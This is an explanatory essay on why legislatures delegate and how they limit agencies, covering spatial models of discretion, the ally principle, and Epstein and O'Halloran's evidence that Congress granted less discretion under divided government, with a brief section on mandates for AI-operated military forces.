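# Delegation under divided government: detailed limits, vague compromises and mandates for AI-operated forces

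## Why legislatures delegate and how they limit an agent in advance

A legislature delegates when it hands part of its power over policy to someone else, most often a government agency under the executive. Modern legislatures do this constantly. A statute on air pollution or radio licenses, for example, settles some questions and leaves the rest to officials. Political scientists have spent several decades studying why some statutes leave officials much more to decide than others do.

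Standard explanations of delegation include political conflict, which seems to make some laws more detailed and others vaguer. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *A Comparative Theory of Legislation, Discretion, and the Policymaking Process*, write that politicians have a stronger incentive to fill statutes with detail the further their goals diverge from those of bureaucrats. But lawmakers also have to agree with one another on a single text, and when they want different things, they may be able to settle only on wording that each side reads in its own way. Which effect prevails depends on who is in conflict with whom and on whose consent the text needs.

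### Principals, agents and the reasons to delegate

A principal gives a task to an agent, who carries it out. Here the principal is a legislature or a government, and the agent may be a regulatory commission, a ministry or an army. The mandate is the legal text that fixes what the agent must, may and may not do. Huber and Shipan (2002) describe statutes in much the same terms in *Laws, Bureaucratic Autonomy, and the Comparative Study of Delegation*. Discretion is the range of outcomes the agent can choose from without breaking its mandate. The implementer is whoever turns the mandate into action and so uses the discretion. This is often the agent itself, though an agency can pass work on to a regional office or a contractor.

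No mandate settles every question. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, picture the decisions in a law as a pyramid. For Social Security, the US public pension program, the top includes who receives benefits and on what basis, and the bottom includes details such as when to mail the checks. Congress has to decide the questions at the top itself, but it seldom finds it useful, or even possible, to write the details at the bottom into law. It can choose whether to decide or delegate the questions in between, a choice Epstein and O'Halloran compare to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it.

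One reason lawmakers delegate is policy uncertainty, meaning that they often know little about what a policy will lead to when they write the law. An agency can hire specialists, run tests and adjust as results come in. Epstein and O'Halloran add that a congressional committee has less reason than an agency to study a subject, because the committee must still get its proposal past the full chamber, which may change it, while an agency's ruling takes effect directly.

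All legislatures also have limited legislative capacity, meaning the staff, time and expertise to write detailed law. Members who spend hours on technical clauses have less time for work that wins votes. Airline safety combines these reasons for delegating. The subject is technical, legislators and the executive want much the same thing, and voters give little credit for safe flights but heavy blame for a crash.

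Avoiding blame is a separate motive for delegating. Postell (2019), in *The Legislative Politics of Legislative Delegation*, describes an older view, the "abdication hypothesis", that members of Congress care more about reelection than about policy. On this view, they take credit for a popular goal, such as clean air, and leave an unelected agency to impose the costs. Postell finds this view incomplete because agencies often respond when members try to influence them after delegating, and members would not keep trying if they were indifferent to the result.

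Lawmakers sometimes delegate to keep themselves from trading votes. In the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930, Congress set import duties itself, and members traded votes to protect their local industries. Epstein and O'Halloran quote two legal scholars who say the industries largely worked out the numbers, so the act's exact figures did not mean that legislators had weighed each one. Four years later, Congress gave the president power to change tariffs set by earlier acts.

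An agent may use delegated power to pursue goals other than the legislature's. Presidents, interest groups and courts all influence agencies, and officials have their own careers and independence to protect. Officials also know more about their work than the legislators who oversee them, so a legislator may not be able to tell a sound technical judgment from a self-serving one. Political scientists call the resulting gap between an agency's policy and what the enacting coalition wanted "bureaucratic drift". The enacting coalition is everyone whose consent the law needed, including an executive with a veto.

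Legislators can reduce drift by writing more detail into the law, but this reduces the flexibility for which they delegated. The political scientist Terry Moe, whom Epstein and O'Halloran quote, observed that lawmakers who specify everything in "excruciating detail" also leave agencies with cumbersome and technically inappropriate structures. How much detail a legislature writes depends partly on how far its preferences lie from the executive's, a relation that spatial models formalize.

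### A fixed figure and an open instruction

At the end of 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by 11 percent. According to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Act Amendments, End of 1973*, the increase was 7 percent for March through May 1974 and the full 11 percent from June. The agency estimated that the average retired worker's monthly benefit would rise from $167 to $179 and then to $186. Officials applying this provision had nothing to decide, because the law fixed the amount, the recipients and the dates.

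Epstein and O'Halloran list the act among laws that gave the executive no discretion. This is true of the benefit increase, but the act also let the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare waive program requirements for existing experimental projects where the Secretary found this appropriate. A pension increase is naturally written with a figure and a date, so the precision of this one does not point to distrust. President Nixon, a Republican, faced a Democratic Congress, but the Senate passed the bill by 66 votes to none, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 589*, and Nixon signed it ten days later.

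The Communications Act of 1934, by contrast, gives the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) broad discretion. Section 303, reproduced in OpenJurist's *47 USC 303*, directs the FCC to classify radio stations, assign frequencies and set transmitting power "as public convenience, interest, or necessity requires". Under section 307, which GovInfo publishes in the official US Code, the Commission must grant a license if the public convenience, interest or necessity "will be served thereby". If two companies wanted the same frequency, one promising local news and the other a stronger signal, the Commission could choose either and stay within its mandate. But section 307 combines this open standard with a hard limit of eight years on the term of a broadcasting license.

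US constitutional law sets a minimum for such instructions. In *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025), the Supreme Court restated that Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" by making clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. This standard is easy to meet. The Food and Drug Law Institute (FDLI) notes that the Court has struck down statutes on this ground only in 1935 and has accepted instructions to regulate in the "public interest".

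In the 2025 case, the Court also refused the challengers' request for a numerical cap on the money that the FCC collects from telephone companies to subsidize service for rural and low-income customers. It reasoned that a statute can leave an agency with boundless power even if it contains a number, and that standards in words can bind closely. The act required contributions to be "sufficient" for the program. The Court read that word as both a floor and a ceiling, because other clauses spelled out whom the program serves and which services qualify. How much discretion a mandate leaves therefore depends on which actions it rules out.

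### Limits before the agent acts, and control afterwards

An ex ante limit is a constraint that lawmakers write into the mandate before the agent acts. Ex post control is correction afterward, through hearings, budgets, courts or new law.

Ex post control is limited because it comes after the decision, takes legislators' time, and suffers from the agency's advantage in information. New law also needs the consent of both chambers and, short of an override, the president, so an agency that satisfies one of them may escape correction. Legislators can reduce the effort of monitoring. Epstein and O'Halloran describe two styles, which researchers have named "police patrols" and "fire alarms". In a police patrol, legislators look for trouble themselves, while in a fire alarm system they wait for affected groups to complain.

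Outside observers can't easily tell how well these controls work. Congress seldom punishes an agency by cutting its budget, which could mean either that Congress has lost control or that the threat alone keeps officials in line.

Limits set in advance can apply to substance or to procedure. A limit on substance narrows the outcomes an agency can choose. A farm law might let an agency set price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of "parity", a benchmark for fair farm prices. A workplace safety law might fix the limit for airborne benzene at one part per million. Officials who departed from that figure would lose in court, without Congress having to pass a new law.

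A limit on procedure leaves the outcome open and controls how the agent reaches it. The agency may have to consult another department, hold public hearings, meet a deadline or report to Congress. Epstein and O'Halloran compiled fourteen kinds of constraint for their study of US laws, among them:

| Constraint | What the law requires or provides |
|---|---|
| Reporting | The agency reports on its rulemaking |
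| Consultation | The agency consults named public or private parties before final action |
| Public hearings | The agency hears the public |
| Time limits | The delegated authority expires after a fixed period |
| Spending limits | The agency may spend no more than a set amount on an activity |
| Legislative action | The agency's decision takes effect only if Congress approves it |
| Appeals | People whom a decision harms can challenge it |

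They call all fourteen procedural, although a spending ceiling also decides some of the substance. The distinction between procedural and substantive limits is useful but not exact.

A major attraction of procedural rules is that legislators can write them without knowing which policy is right. Postell recounts the argument of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that lawmakers use procedure to "stack the deck". A law that makes an agency publish its proposals and answer comments gives organized groups a way to influence its decisions. If lawmakers choose the right groups, those groups will defend the original bargain long after the coalition that struck it has broken up. This protection is indirect, because an agency can consult every required group, answer every comment and still adopt a policy that the lawmakers who wrote the law dislike.

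A long statute may therefore leave a lot undecided. *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking*, another chapter by Huber and Shipan, treats laws as building plans that can describe a problem or its solution, require actions or forbid them, and focus on the policy itself or the procedure for making it. Ten pages of rules on hearings and reports may leave an agent more discretion over policy than one sentence that specifies a number.

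### Vague wording and broad wording

Political scientists often call any law that leaves the agent much room "vague," but lawyers distinguish vague mandates from broad ones. A mandate is vague if its key terms leave unclear which of several actions it requires or allows. A broad mandate can still be clear if it leaves no doubt that the agent may choose among many actions.

Goodson (2024), in *Discretion Is Not (Chevron) Deference*, illustrates vagueness with the term "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. It could mean each device in a factory that emits pollution, the whole factory, or both, depending on the program. The Supreme Court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's choice of the whole factory in the 1984 Chevron case, and for forty years courts deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of such terms. Goodson argues that words like "reasonable", "appropriate" and "in the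 public interest" are different. Congress meant the agency to choose how to apply them, so although they have no precise definition, nobody needs to work out which one Congress had in mind.

Who fills a gap in a US statute depends on whether the statute is unclear or grants discretion. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended Chevron deference in 2024, so judges now settle the best reading of an unclear term themselves. Where a statute grants discretion, judges must, under the same ruling, respect the grant, fix its boundaries and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. Legally, a vague term may therefore now give an agency less room than a broad grant of discretion. In practice, the agency still acts first on its own reading, and a court corrects that reading only if someone brings a case.

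Goodson concedes that the line between the two is not always clear, and courts have had trouble drawing it. A federal appeals court called "just and reasonable", the standard for electricity rates, an ambiguous phrase, then upheld the regulator's decision as a choice within its discretion. The text alone may also not show why lawmakers chose open-ended wording. They may have trusted the agency to choose well, or they may have failed to agree and left the dispute unresolved. Bargaining over wording explains only the second case.

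### Divided government and coalition government

The conflict between legislators and those who implement their mandates takes different forms under different constitutions. In a presidential system, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, so the two can belong to rival parties. Government is divided when a party other than the chief executive's controls at least one chamber. The legislators who write the mandate then face an implementer directed by a rival.

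In a parliamentary system, the cabinet depends on the support of parliament. When several parties share the cabinet, the important conflict is often between those parties. A minister from one party carries out laws that the other parties also had to agree to, and they may fear that the minister will favor his or her own party's program when doing so. Huber and Shipan give the two systems separate chapters, and applying evidence from one to the other requires an argument.

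Divided government in the United States gives Congress a motive to write detailed limits into law, but it also makes those limits harder to enact. The president directs most of the agencies that will use the delegated discretion, so a hostile Congress has reason to constrain them. But the president can veto a bill that constrains them too tightly, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

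### Mandates for an AI force

An AI force is a military organization in which AI systems make a large share of operational decisions, such as which vehicles to track, where to send drones or when to open fire. A legislature that authorizes such a force must decide how detailed to make its instructions, as in any delegation, but it is harder to identify who will implement them. Human officers can interpret a phrase like "necessary measures" in light of training and custom, ask a superior what it means, or refuse an order they think unlawful. In an AI force, officials or contractors may turn the phrase into instructions and settings before an operation begins, or they may pass it on largely unchanged and leave the system's training to determine the result. The resulting interpretation can then govern every unit that runs the same software, and the force can act on it much faster than hearings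 or lawsuits can proceed. Lawmakers who cannot count on correcting the force afterwards therefore have more reason to word the authorization carefully.

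## How conflict with the executive leads a legislature to grant less discretion

A legislature that delegates can use an agency's knowledge but risks bureaucratic drift, which it may be unable to undo later. It must therefore decide in advance how tightly to limit the agency. Epstein and O'Halloran analyze this decision with a spatial model, which represents policies and preferences as positions on a line and disagreement as the distance between them.

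### The moves in the model

A reservoir can serve as an illustration. Suppose that a law sets up an agency to manage the water level. The legislature wants the water at its normal mark, which counts as 0. The policy p is the amount of water, in meters, that the agency adds, or releases if p is negative. The weather also raises or lowers the level by an amount s, which nobody knows when the legislature votes. The final level is the outcome:

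outcome = p + s

The shock s is uniform on the range from −R to R, meaning that every value in it is equally likely. R thus measures policy uncertainty. The legislature's loss is the square of the outcome, so missing the mark by 0.6 meters costs nine times as much as missing it by 0.2. The players move in this order:

1. The legislature chooses a limit d. The agency may add or release at most d meters. If d is 0, the agency has no discretion and policy stays at 0.
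2. The president appoints the head of the agency and so sets its ideal point X, the water level it likes best. The legislature knows the president's views and can foresee X when it chooses d.
3. The agency learns s.
4. The agency chooses p within the limit and brings the water as close to X as it can.

In this example the president wants more water for power stations, so X is positive. A larger X means more conflict between the legislature and the executive.

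A limit on discretion can be compared with two extremes. With no discretion, the weather alone determines the water level, and the legislature's expected loss is the average of s², which is R²/3. With unlimited discretion, the agency offsets the weather and holds the water at X in every season, for a loss of X². The first choice leaves the legislature with random errors and the second with a predictable bias, while a limit produces some of each.

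### Finding the best limit

The agency wants to set p at X − s. If this amount is within the limit, the outcome is X. If the agency wants to add more than d in a very dry season, it can add only d, and the outcome, s + d, is below X. If it wants to release more than d in a very wet season, it can release only d, and the outcome, s − d, is above X.

Averaging the squared outcomes over all values of s gives the legislature's expected loss. For limits between 0 and R − X, it is:

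L(d) = [(R − d)³/3 + dX²] / R

The slope of this function is [X² − (R − d)²] / R. The slope is negative as long as R − d is greater than X, so a looser limit reduces the loss. It reaches zero when R − d equals X, and beyond that point a looser limit increases the loss. The best limit for any X between 0 and R is therefore:

d = R − X

If X equals or exceeds R, the slope is never negative, and the legislature grants no discretion at all.

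This result holds because a slightly looser limit matters only in seasons when the limit stops the agency from reaching X. The extra water helps in the driest of these seasons, when the water is below the legislature's mark, and hurts in the milder ones, when it is already above the mark. At d = R − X the outcomes in these seasons spread evenly from −X to X, so the gains and harms cancel. This is a precise case of Epstein and O'Halloran's general claim that legislators set limits where the gains and losses from delegating slightly more are equal.

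Only the limit on adding water restrains the agency. Even in the wettest season, when s equals R, the agency wants to release R − X meters, which is exactly what the law permits. The mandate therefore constrains the agency only in the direction in which the agency disagrees with the legislature.

The same reasoning gives the average bias, which is the water's average height above 0. The limit constrains the agency in a share X/R of seasons, and outcomes in those seasons average 0. In all other seasons the outcome is X. The average bias is therefore X(1 − X/R), and the expected loss with the best limit is X² − (2/3)X³/R.

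### Worked examples

Suppose that R is 1 meter and X is 0.6, so the legislature sets d at 0.4. If rain raises the level by 0.5, the agency adds 0.1 and reaches its preferred 0.6. If a drought lowers the level by 0.5, the agency would like to add 1.1 but may add only 0.4, so the water ends at −0.1, close to the legislature's mark. The following table compares this conflict with a milder one, both at this level of uncertainty and at a higher one.

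| R | X | Best limit d | Average bias | Loss with best limit | Loss with unlimited discretion | Loss with no discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.216 | 0.360 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.288 | 0.360 | 1.333 |

When conflict is mild, the limit hardly matters, because the legislature's loss would be only slightly larger under unlimited discretion. When X is 0.6 and R is 1, the limit matters a great deal. A legislature that had to choose between unlimited discretion and none would refuse to delegate, because its loss would be 0.360 with unlimited discretion and 0.333 with none. A limit lets it delegate and reduces its loss to 0.216. Limits written into law can therefore make delegation to an opponent acceptable.

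The average bias is a poor guide to how well delegation works. With R at 1, the bias peaks at 0.25 when X is 0.5 and then falls. At X = 0.9 it is only 0.09, but the expected loss is 0.324, barely lower than with no delegation, because the limit is so tight that the weather again determines most outcomes.

Doubling R raises the best limit by one meter at both levels of conflict. The agency's knowledge is more useful when the weather is less predictable, so the legislature accepts more bias to get it. A legislature at odds with the president may therefore grant more discretion on an uncertain subject (1.4 meters) than a friendly one grants on a predictable subject (0.8 meters), although its grant is a smaller share of R (70 percent against 80 percent). Anyone who compares real statutes must separate the effect of conflict from that of uncertainty, and decide whether to measure discretion in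 absolute terms or relative to the uncertainty.

Laussel and Long (2019) study how voters should write rules for a future politician whose preferred policy they do not know. Voters should allow a wider range of policies when they know less about the state of the world, but a narrower range when they know less about the politician's bias. They should also set both a floor and a cap, because the politician might err in either direction. Legislators are in a similar position when they write a statute that will outlast the current president.

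### What a committee can tell the floor

Epstein and O'Halloran also include a legislative committee, which gives the full chamber, or "floor", another source of expertise. They draw on the view that legislatures create committees mainly to gather information. The more information a committee can credibly pass on, the less the floor needs the agency.

In the reservoir example with R at 1, suppose the committee learns whether the season will be wet or dry. If the floor believes its report, it can adjust the water by half a meter in the right direction and write that into law. The remaining shock then ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5. With X at 0.2, the best limit falls from 0.8 to 0.3. With X at 0.6, the conflict now exceeds the remaining uncertainty, so the floor grants no discretion. Its expected loss is 0.083, compared with 0.216 if it had delegated without the report.

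Committee members who want high water have a motive to predict drought, and a floor that knows this will discount their report. In Epstein and O'Halloran's account, such differences in preferences leave the floor with some uncertainty that the committee's expertise cannot remove. The floor therefore delegates more when it is in conflict with its committee and less when it is in conflict with the president.

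### How far the assumptions hold

The model has a single policy dimension, but most laws settle several questions. A president may agree with the legislature about the water level and disagree about the price of water. The legislature would then grant wide discretion over the level and little over the price, and a single number for conflict or discretion would not show the difference.

The model also treats the legislature as one pivotal legislator, whose preference decides the outcome. This is reasonable for a single chamber that votes by majority on one dimension, where the member in the middle is pivotal. It is less reasonable when a law needs the consent of several parties, including a president with a veto. Suppose the House prefers a level of 0 and the Senate 0.4, while R is 1 and the agency prefers 0.6. By the same calculation for each chamber, the House would let the agency add at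 most 0.4 meters and the Senate at most 1.2. The model doesn't include how the chambers settle this difference, so it cannot predict what law they will write.

A third assumption is that agencies obey the limits. If the legislature expected the agency to ignore them, its expected loss would be X². With R at 1 and X at 0.6, that is a larger loss than if the legislature set a fixed policy itself, provided it could do so without relying on the same agency. Weak enforcement can therefore lead a legislature that would have granted limited discretion to refuse to delegate.

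Finally, the president in the model fully controls the agency's goals. Real agencies also respond to courts, their own staff and outside groups, which is partly why *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) treats the two subjects together. If a president who prefers 0.6 can move the agency only to 0.3, the best limit with R at 1 is 0.7 rather than 0.4. Divided government should therefore reduce discretion most in agencies that the president can direct closely.

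### The ally principle and its exceptions

The formula d = R − X is one version of what political scientists call the "ally principle". Palus and Yackee (2017), in *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, introduce it as a common explanation of why elected officials delegate. The term covers two related claims. A principal who can choose among agents picks the one whose goals are closest to its own, and a principal gives an agent more discretion the closer their goals are. The second claim matters more for the US Congress, which usually has to work with agency heads the president has chosen.

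Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, find that surprisingly few such results depend on risk aversion, the special dislike of large misses that squared losses express. The result in the reservoir model doesn't depend on it either. The best limit is still R − X if the legislature's loss is the distance from 0 rather than its square.

Many more results depend on the assumption that uncertainty is fixed relative to policies, which Bendor and Meirowitz say researchers had ignored. In the reservoir model, the same rain falls whatever the agency does, so an agency that knows s can reach any level the law allows. Many policies do not work this way. A new job-training program may have uncertain effects of its own, and knowing how the existing program performs may reveal little about them. An agent may then be unable to produce exactly the outcome it wants, and a principal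 can be less sure that the agent whose goals are closest to its own will deliver the best result.

Bendor and Meirowitz also relate delegation to commitment, the cost of acquiring expertise, monitoring and having several principals. Commitment is a familiar exception to the ally principle. A government may want low inflation but expect to be tempted to print money before an election. It can do better by delegating to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, because that person will resist the temptation.

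A legislature can also do better with an informed agency that disagrees with it, if the agency is tightly limited, than with an uninformed agency that shares its goal. In the reservoir example with R at 1, the legislature's expected loss is 0.333 when the agency shares its goal exactly but never learns the shock. The loss falls to 0.216 when the agency is informed, has X at 0.6 and is under the right limit.

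The best rule changes again when the agent starts out uninformed and can learn about the state of the world at a cost. In Ball and Gao's (2023) model, the principal then does best to cap high decisions and forbid a range around the decision the agent would favor without learning anything. In the reservoir case, the law might forbid leaving the gates at their usual setting, so that the manager has to find out whether to open or close them. But the rule can force a decision that both sides consider worse than a forbidden one. Ball and Gao show that, under certain conditions on the cost of learning, the principal prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none.

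*The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, an article in *Economics and Politics*, finds another exception to the ally principle. It replaces the usual single agent with an institution of many people who have different preferences, and hierarchy alone is then enough to undercut the principle. To see how this might happen, suppose that the legislature prefers a water level of 0, an agency's staff prefer 0.4, and the outcome always falls halfway between what the staff and their head want. A head who shares the legislature's ideal produces a level of 0.2, while one who prefers −0.4 produces exactly 0, so the legislature would rather have the head who disagrees with it.

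These exceptions mostly concern whom a principal would choose. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, challenge the claim about how much room a given agent should get. They start from the economist Bengt Holmström's 1984 benchmark, which has the same structure as the reservoir model. In that benchmark, a more biased agent always gets a smaller set of permitted decisions, as long as the principal delegates at all. Anesi and Seidmann change only the number of values the state of the world can take, limiting it to a few, as when the evidence in a trial either clears the defendant, proves murder, or proves a killing but leaves the defendant's guilt in doubt.

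The simplest case has two equally likely states. The principal wants a decision of 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and the agent always wants b more than the principal does. If b is at most 0.5, the principal can permit only 0 and 1 and get exactly what it wants, because the agent never prefers the wrong one. If b is 0.6, this fails because the agent wants 0.6 in the first state, which is closer to 1 than to 0. The principal then does best by permitting 0.1 and 1.1 instead, which leaves the agent indifferent in the first state, where by assumption it takes the lower decision. If b is 0.8, the best pair is 0.3 and 1.3.

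In this example, the two permitted decisions move upward as conflict grows but stay one unit apart, so the agent has no less discretion. The principal's expected loss rises from 0.01 at b = 0.6 to 0.09 at b = 0.8. Delegation loses its value only when b reaches 1, and the principal then fixes a single decision of 0.5.

How much this weakens the prediction depends on how many different conditions the law has to cover. In an earlier version of the paper, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) prove that the best permitted sets approach Holmström's as the number of possible conditions, or states, grows. For a subject with many of them, such as weather or market prices, discretion should shrink fairly steadily as conflict increases. If an agency faces only a few distinct situations, moderate changes in conflict may leave its discretion unchanged, until the legislature withdraws it altogether.

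## Evidence from US federal laws, 1947 to 1992

The spatial model predicts that a legislature will grant less discretion as its goals and the executive's move apart. To test this, *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) scored 257 major US laws by how much discretion each granted. Congress granted less discretion under divided government than under unified government, when one party held the presidency and both chambers. This was mainly because it delegated fewer decisions. The detailed results below come from a 1997 draft of the book, which covers the same 257 laws.

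### How the score works

Epstein and O'Halloran extended the political scientist David Mayhew's list of important postwar laws through 1992. They worked mainly from the laws' summaries in Congressional Quarterly, a publication that reports on Congress. Each summary breaks a law into its major provisions, and Epstein and O'Halloran recorded whether each provision gave significant policy discretion to another part of government. A law's delegation ratio is the share of its major provisions that delegate to the executive.

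They then checked each law for the fourteen kinds of constraint. Besides reporting duties, hearings, time limits and the others described earlier, the list includes limits on appointments, rulemaking requirements, exemptions and legislative vetoes, which let Congress cancel an agency's decision. The constraint ratio is the number of kinds that appear in the law, divided by fourteen. The two ratios give the score:

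discretion = delegation × (1 − constraint)

In a trade law that Epstein and O'Halloran use as an example, 41 percent of the provisions delegate power and seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint appear. They calculate the law's discretion by multiplying the share of provisions that delegate by the share of constraints that are absent, which gives 0.41 × 0.5, or 20.5 percent. Subtracting the constraint ratio from the delegation ratio would give minus 9 percent, which makes no sense as an amount of discretion. Multiplying avoids this because constraints then reduce only the power that the law delegates. An eighth kind of constraint would lower the score by about 3 points.

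Two laws can get the same score in different ways. A law that delegates in 20.5 percent of its provisions without any constraint scores the same as the trade law, which delegates twice as often but under seven kinds of constraint. An agency might find these two laws very different to work under.

Twenty-five of the laws, nearly a tenth of the sample, delegate nothing and score 0 percent. Two score 100 percent, which means that every major provision delegates and none of the fourteen constraints appears.

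The score is only loosely related to the limit d in the reservoir example, which set how far the agency could move the water level. Coders mark each provision as either delegating or not. If one farm law let an agency set price supports between 60 and 90 percent of parity and another allowed only 80 to 90 percent, both provisions could count as delegating. The score would not reflect the tighter limit unless the coder judged the remaining choice no longer significant.

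### Unified and divided government compared

In the chapter *Delegation and Congressional-Executive Relations*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) test their argument in several ways. The simplest is to compare average scores under unified and divided government.

| Average score | Unified government | Divided government | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation ratio | 31.0% | 26.3% | −4.7 |
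| Constraint ratio | 29.4% | 32.3% | +2.9 |
| Discretion | 20.9% | 16.2% | −4.7 |

The draft gives the difference in discretion as nearly 30 percent. That is correct if the lower figure is the base, since 4.7 is 29 percent of 16.2. But a fall is usually measured from the higher figure, which makes discretion about 22 percent lower under divided government.

Most of the drop in discretion under divided government comes from delegating less. If the delegation ratio fell from 31.0 to 26.3 percent and the constraint ratio stayed at 29.4 percent, discretion would fall by 3.3 points under the formula. The higher constraint ratio would lower it by another 0.8 points. The remaining 0.6 points arise because applying the formula to the average ratios doesn't give the average discretion across laws. Laws that delegate more also tend to carry more kinds of constraint, and the figures imply that this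 tendency is stronger under divided government.

The rise in constraints is also small in practical terms. An average law has about 4.1 of the fourteen kinds of constraint under unified government and about 4.5 under divided government. The overall difference is not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. The averages are therefore better evidence that a distrustful Congress keeps more decisions for itself than that it imposes more procedures on an agency.

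They also combine two effects that may work against each other. A provision can count as delegation whether lawmakers left it open because they trusted the agency or because they could not agree on its meaning. If divided government makes vague compromises more common, they raise the delegation ratio and hide part of the effect of distrust. The lower average shows that, on balance, divided government reduced discretion in these laws, but it does not show how large either effect was.

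### Estimates that allow for other influences

Averages can mislead if laws passed under divided government differ in other ways. Epstein and O'Halloran therefore also used regression, which estimates the effect of one variable while holding others constant. In the draft's estimate, based on 244 laws, divided government lowers discretion by about 3.2 points, about as much as adding one more kind of constraint to the sample trade law.

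The estimate has a t-statistic of −2.01, so it is about twice as large as its standard error. Epstein and O'Halloran used a one-tailed test, which counts only a result in the predicted direction as evidence for the theory. A two-tailed test is harder to pass, but the estimate would narrowly pass that too at the usual 5 percent level. But its standard error of about 1.6 points implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 6.3 points less discretion, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

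The published book reports two kinds of regression, ordinary least squares and Tobit. Tobit is designed for outcomes with many values at a limit, such as discretion, which is 0 for laws that delegate nothing.

Divided government is a coarse measure of conflict because it treats a president who faces a narrow opposing majority the same as one who faces a large one. Epstein and O'Halloran also tried a finer measure based on each party's share of seats in Congress. It is more weakly related to discretion, which fits poorly with a theory in which discretion shrinks gradually as conflict grows. But a party with a one-seat majority can control committees and the agenda, so control of a chamber may matter more than the size of the majority.

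Another version of the test lets the effect of divided government vary with the "gridlock interval", the range of existing policies that nobody can change because, for any alternative, some player whose consent is necessary prefers the existing policy. These players include a president with enough allies in Congress to sustain a veto and a Senate minority large enough to block a vote. The interval is wider when their preferences are further apart, so this version is closer to a model in which conflict is a distance.

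A wide gridlock interval also affects which laws are available to score. When Congress and the president disagree sharply over a subject, they may enact no law on it. The sample contains only bills that became law, so it leaves out disputes in which Congress could not find acceptable terms for delegating. The laws that passed under divided government may come disproportionately from subjects on which the parties were closer.

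The 244 laws in the sample come from 23 two-year Congresses, 14 of which sat under divided government. Laws from the same Congress share the same president and majorities, so they provide less information about divided government than 244 independent laws would. Treating them as fully independent will overstate the precision of the results.

Divided government was also more common in later years and under Republican presidents. It existed in 10 of the 12 Congresses from 1969 on, but in only 4 of the 11 before. In 13 of the 14 divided Congresses, a Republican president faced a Democratic majority in at least one chamber, while Democrats held the presidency in 8 of the 9 unified ones. Comparing divided and unified government therefore also largely means comparing Republican and Democratic presidents. Some of the same pattern could arise because the two parties' presidents wanted different kinds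 of law.

### How individual members voted

Votes by individual legislators help with this problem, because the same member often serves under presidents of both parties. If a Democrat supports delegation under a Democratic president and opposes it under a Republican one, a fixed view about the proper size of government cannot explain the change.

Epstein and O'Halloran examined 187,385 votes by individual members on proposals that affected executive discretion. They first had to determine what each vote would change. For example, a vote for an amendment that removes a reporting requirement favors more discretion, while a vote for one that adds a deadline favors less. For a vote on a whole bill, they compared the bill with the law that would stay in force if it failed.

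Members of Congress from both parties voted for delegation more often when the president belonged to their own party, so the pattern does not depend on something particular to Republican presidencies. The votes support the link between partisan conflict and discretion more directly than the averages do, because they show lawmakers' own choices.

The number of votes overstates the amount of evidence, because one roll call in the House of Representatives can supply up to 435 member-votes and members of one party often vote together. A member may also support a bill because it is the president's bill and contains policies the party wants, but if the bill also delegates power, the vote counts as support for delegation. Votes on amendments that change only a constraint are better evidence because they separate the question of discretion from the rest of the bill.

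### Which agencies receive the power

Congress can also decide who receives the power it delegates. The president can dismiss the head of a cabinet department at will, while members of an independent commission usually serve fixed terms and are harder to remove. Epstein and O'Halloran found that under divided government Congress tends to give authority to agencies further from the president's direct control. They also examined whether Congress then relies more on the states and the courts to bypass the executive.

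The discretion score counts a provision the same whether it empowers a cabinet secretary or an independent commission. Congress can limit a commission less tightly, because the president has less influence over its goals. A Congress that distrusts the president may therefore grant a great deal of discretion but keep most of it from the president, and the score would then understate the effect of distrust.

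The book opens with one example, the closing of military bases. After a round of closings following the Vietnam War, Democrats complained that the Defense Department's choices had mostly hurt them. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any closure, which stopped closings for about twelve years. By 1988 Cold War tensions had eased and the budget was tight. Closing bases was expected to save between $2 billion and $5 billion a year, but members still did not want to vote for a list that might include bases in their own districts. The Democratic majority also feared that a Republican administration would choose bases for partisan reasons if Congress left the decision to the Pentagon.

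Congress instead created an independent commission of twelve members, whom the secretary of defense chose in consultation with Congress. No more than half of its staff could be former Defense Department employees. The savings from each closure had to cover its costs within six years. The secretary could accept or reject the commission's list only as a whole, and had fifteen days to do so. If the secretary accepted it, the closures took effect unless both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval within 45 working days. The president could veto that resolution.

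The commission recommended closing 86 bases and reorganizing 54 more, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to disapprove. Congress used nearly the same procedure in 1991, 1993 and 1995. The limits on the commission were strict, but they mostly protected its independence and prevented anyone from trading one base for another. The six-year rule, however, limited the substance of its recommendations. Representative Herbert Bateman proposed the rule to protect Fort Monroe in Virginia, where clearing unexploded Civil War shells would have cost so much that closure could not have paid for itself for at least 25 years.

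This case fits the theory, but distrust of the president was only one reason for the design. Members also needed protection from one another, because any of them might organize colleagues to save a local base. In 1990 Representative Susan Molinari did this for the Staten Island naval base by warning other members that their bases could be next. A Congress controlled by the president's own party would have faced the same problem.

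### Criticisms of the measure

Bolton and Thrower (2015), in *The Constraining Power of the Purse*, credit the score as the first to combine delegation and constraint, but find several weaknesses in it. The sample contains only major laws, and Congress may pass different kinds of major law when different parties are in power. Tax laws, for example, delegate less than public works laws. If Congress passed more tax laws under divided government and more public works laws under unified government, average discretion would be lower under divided government even if Congress treated each subject the same way in both periods.

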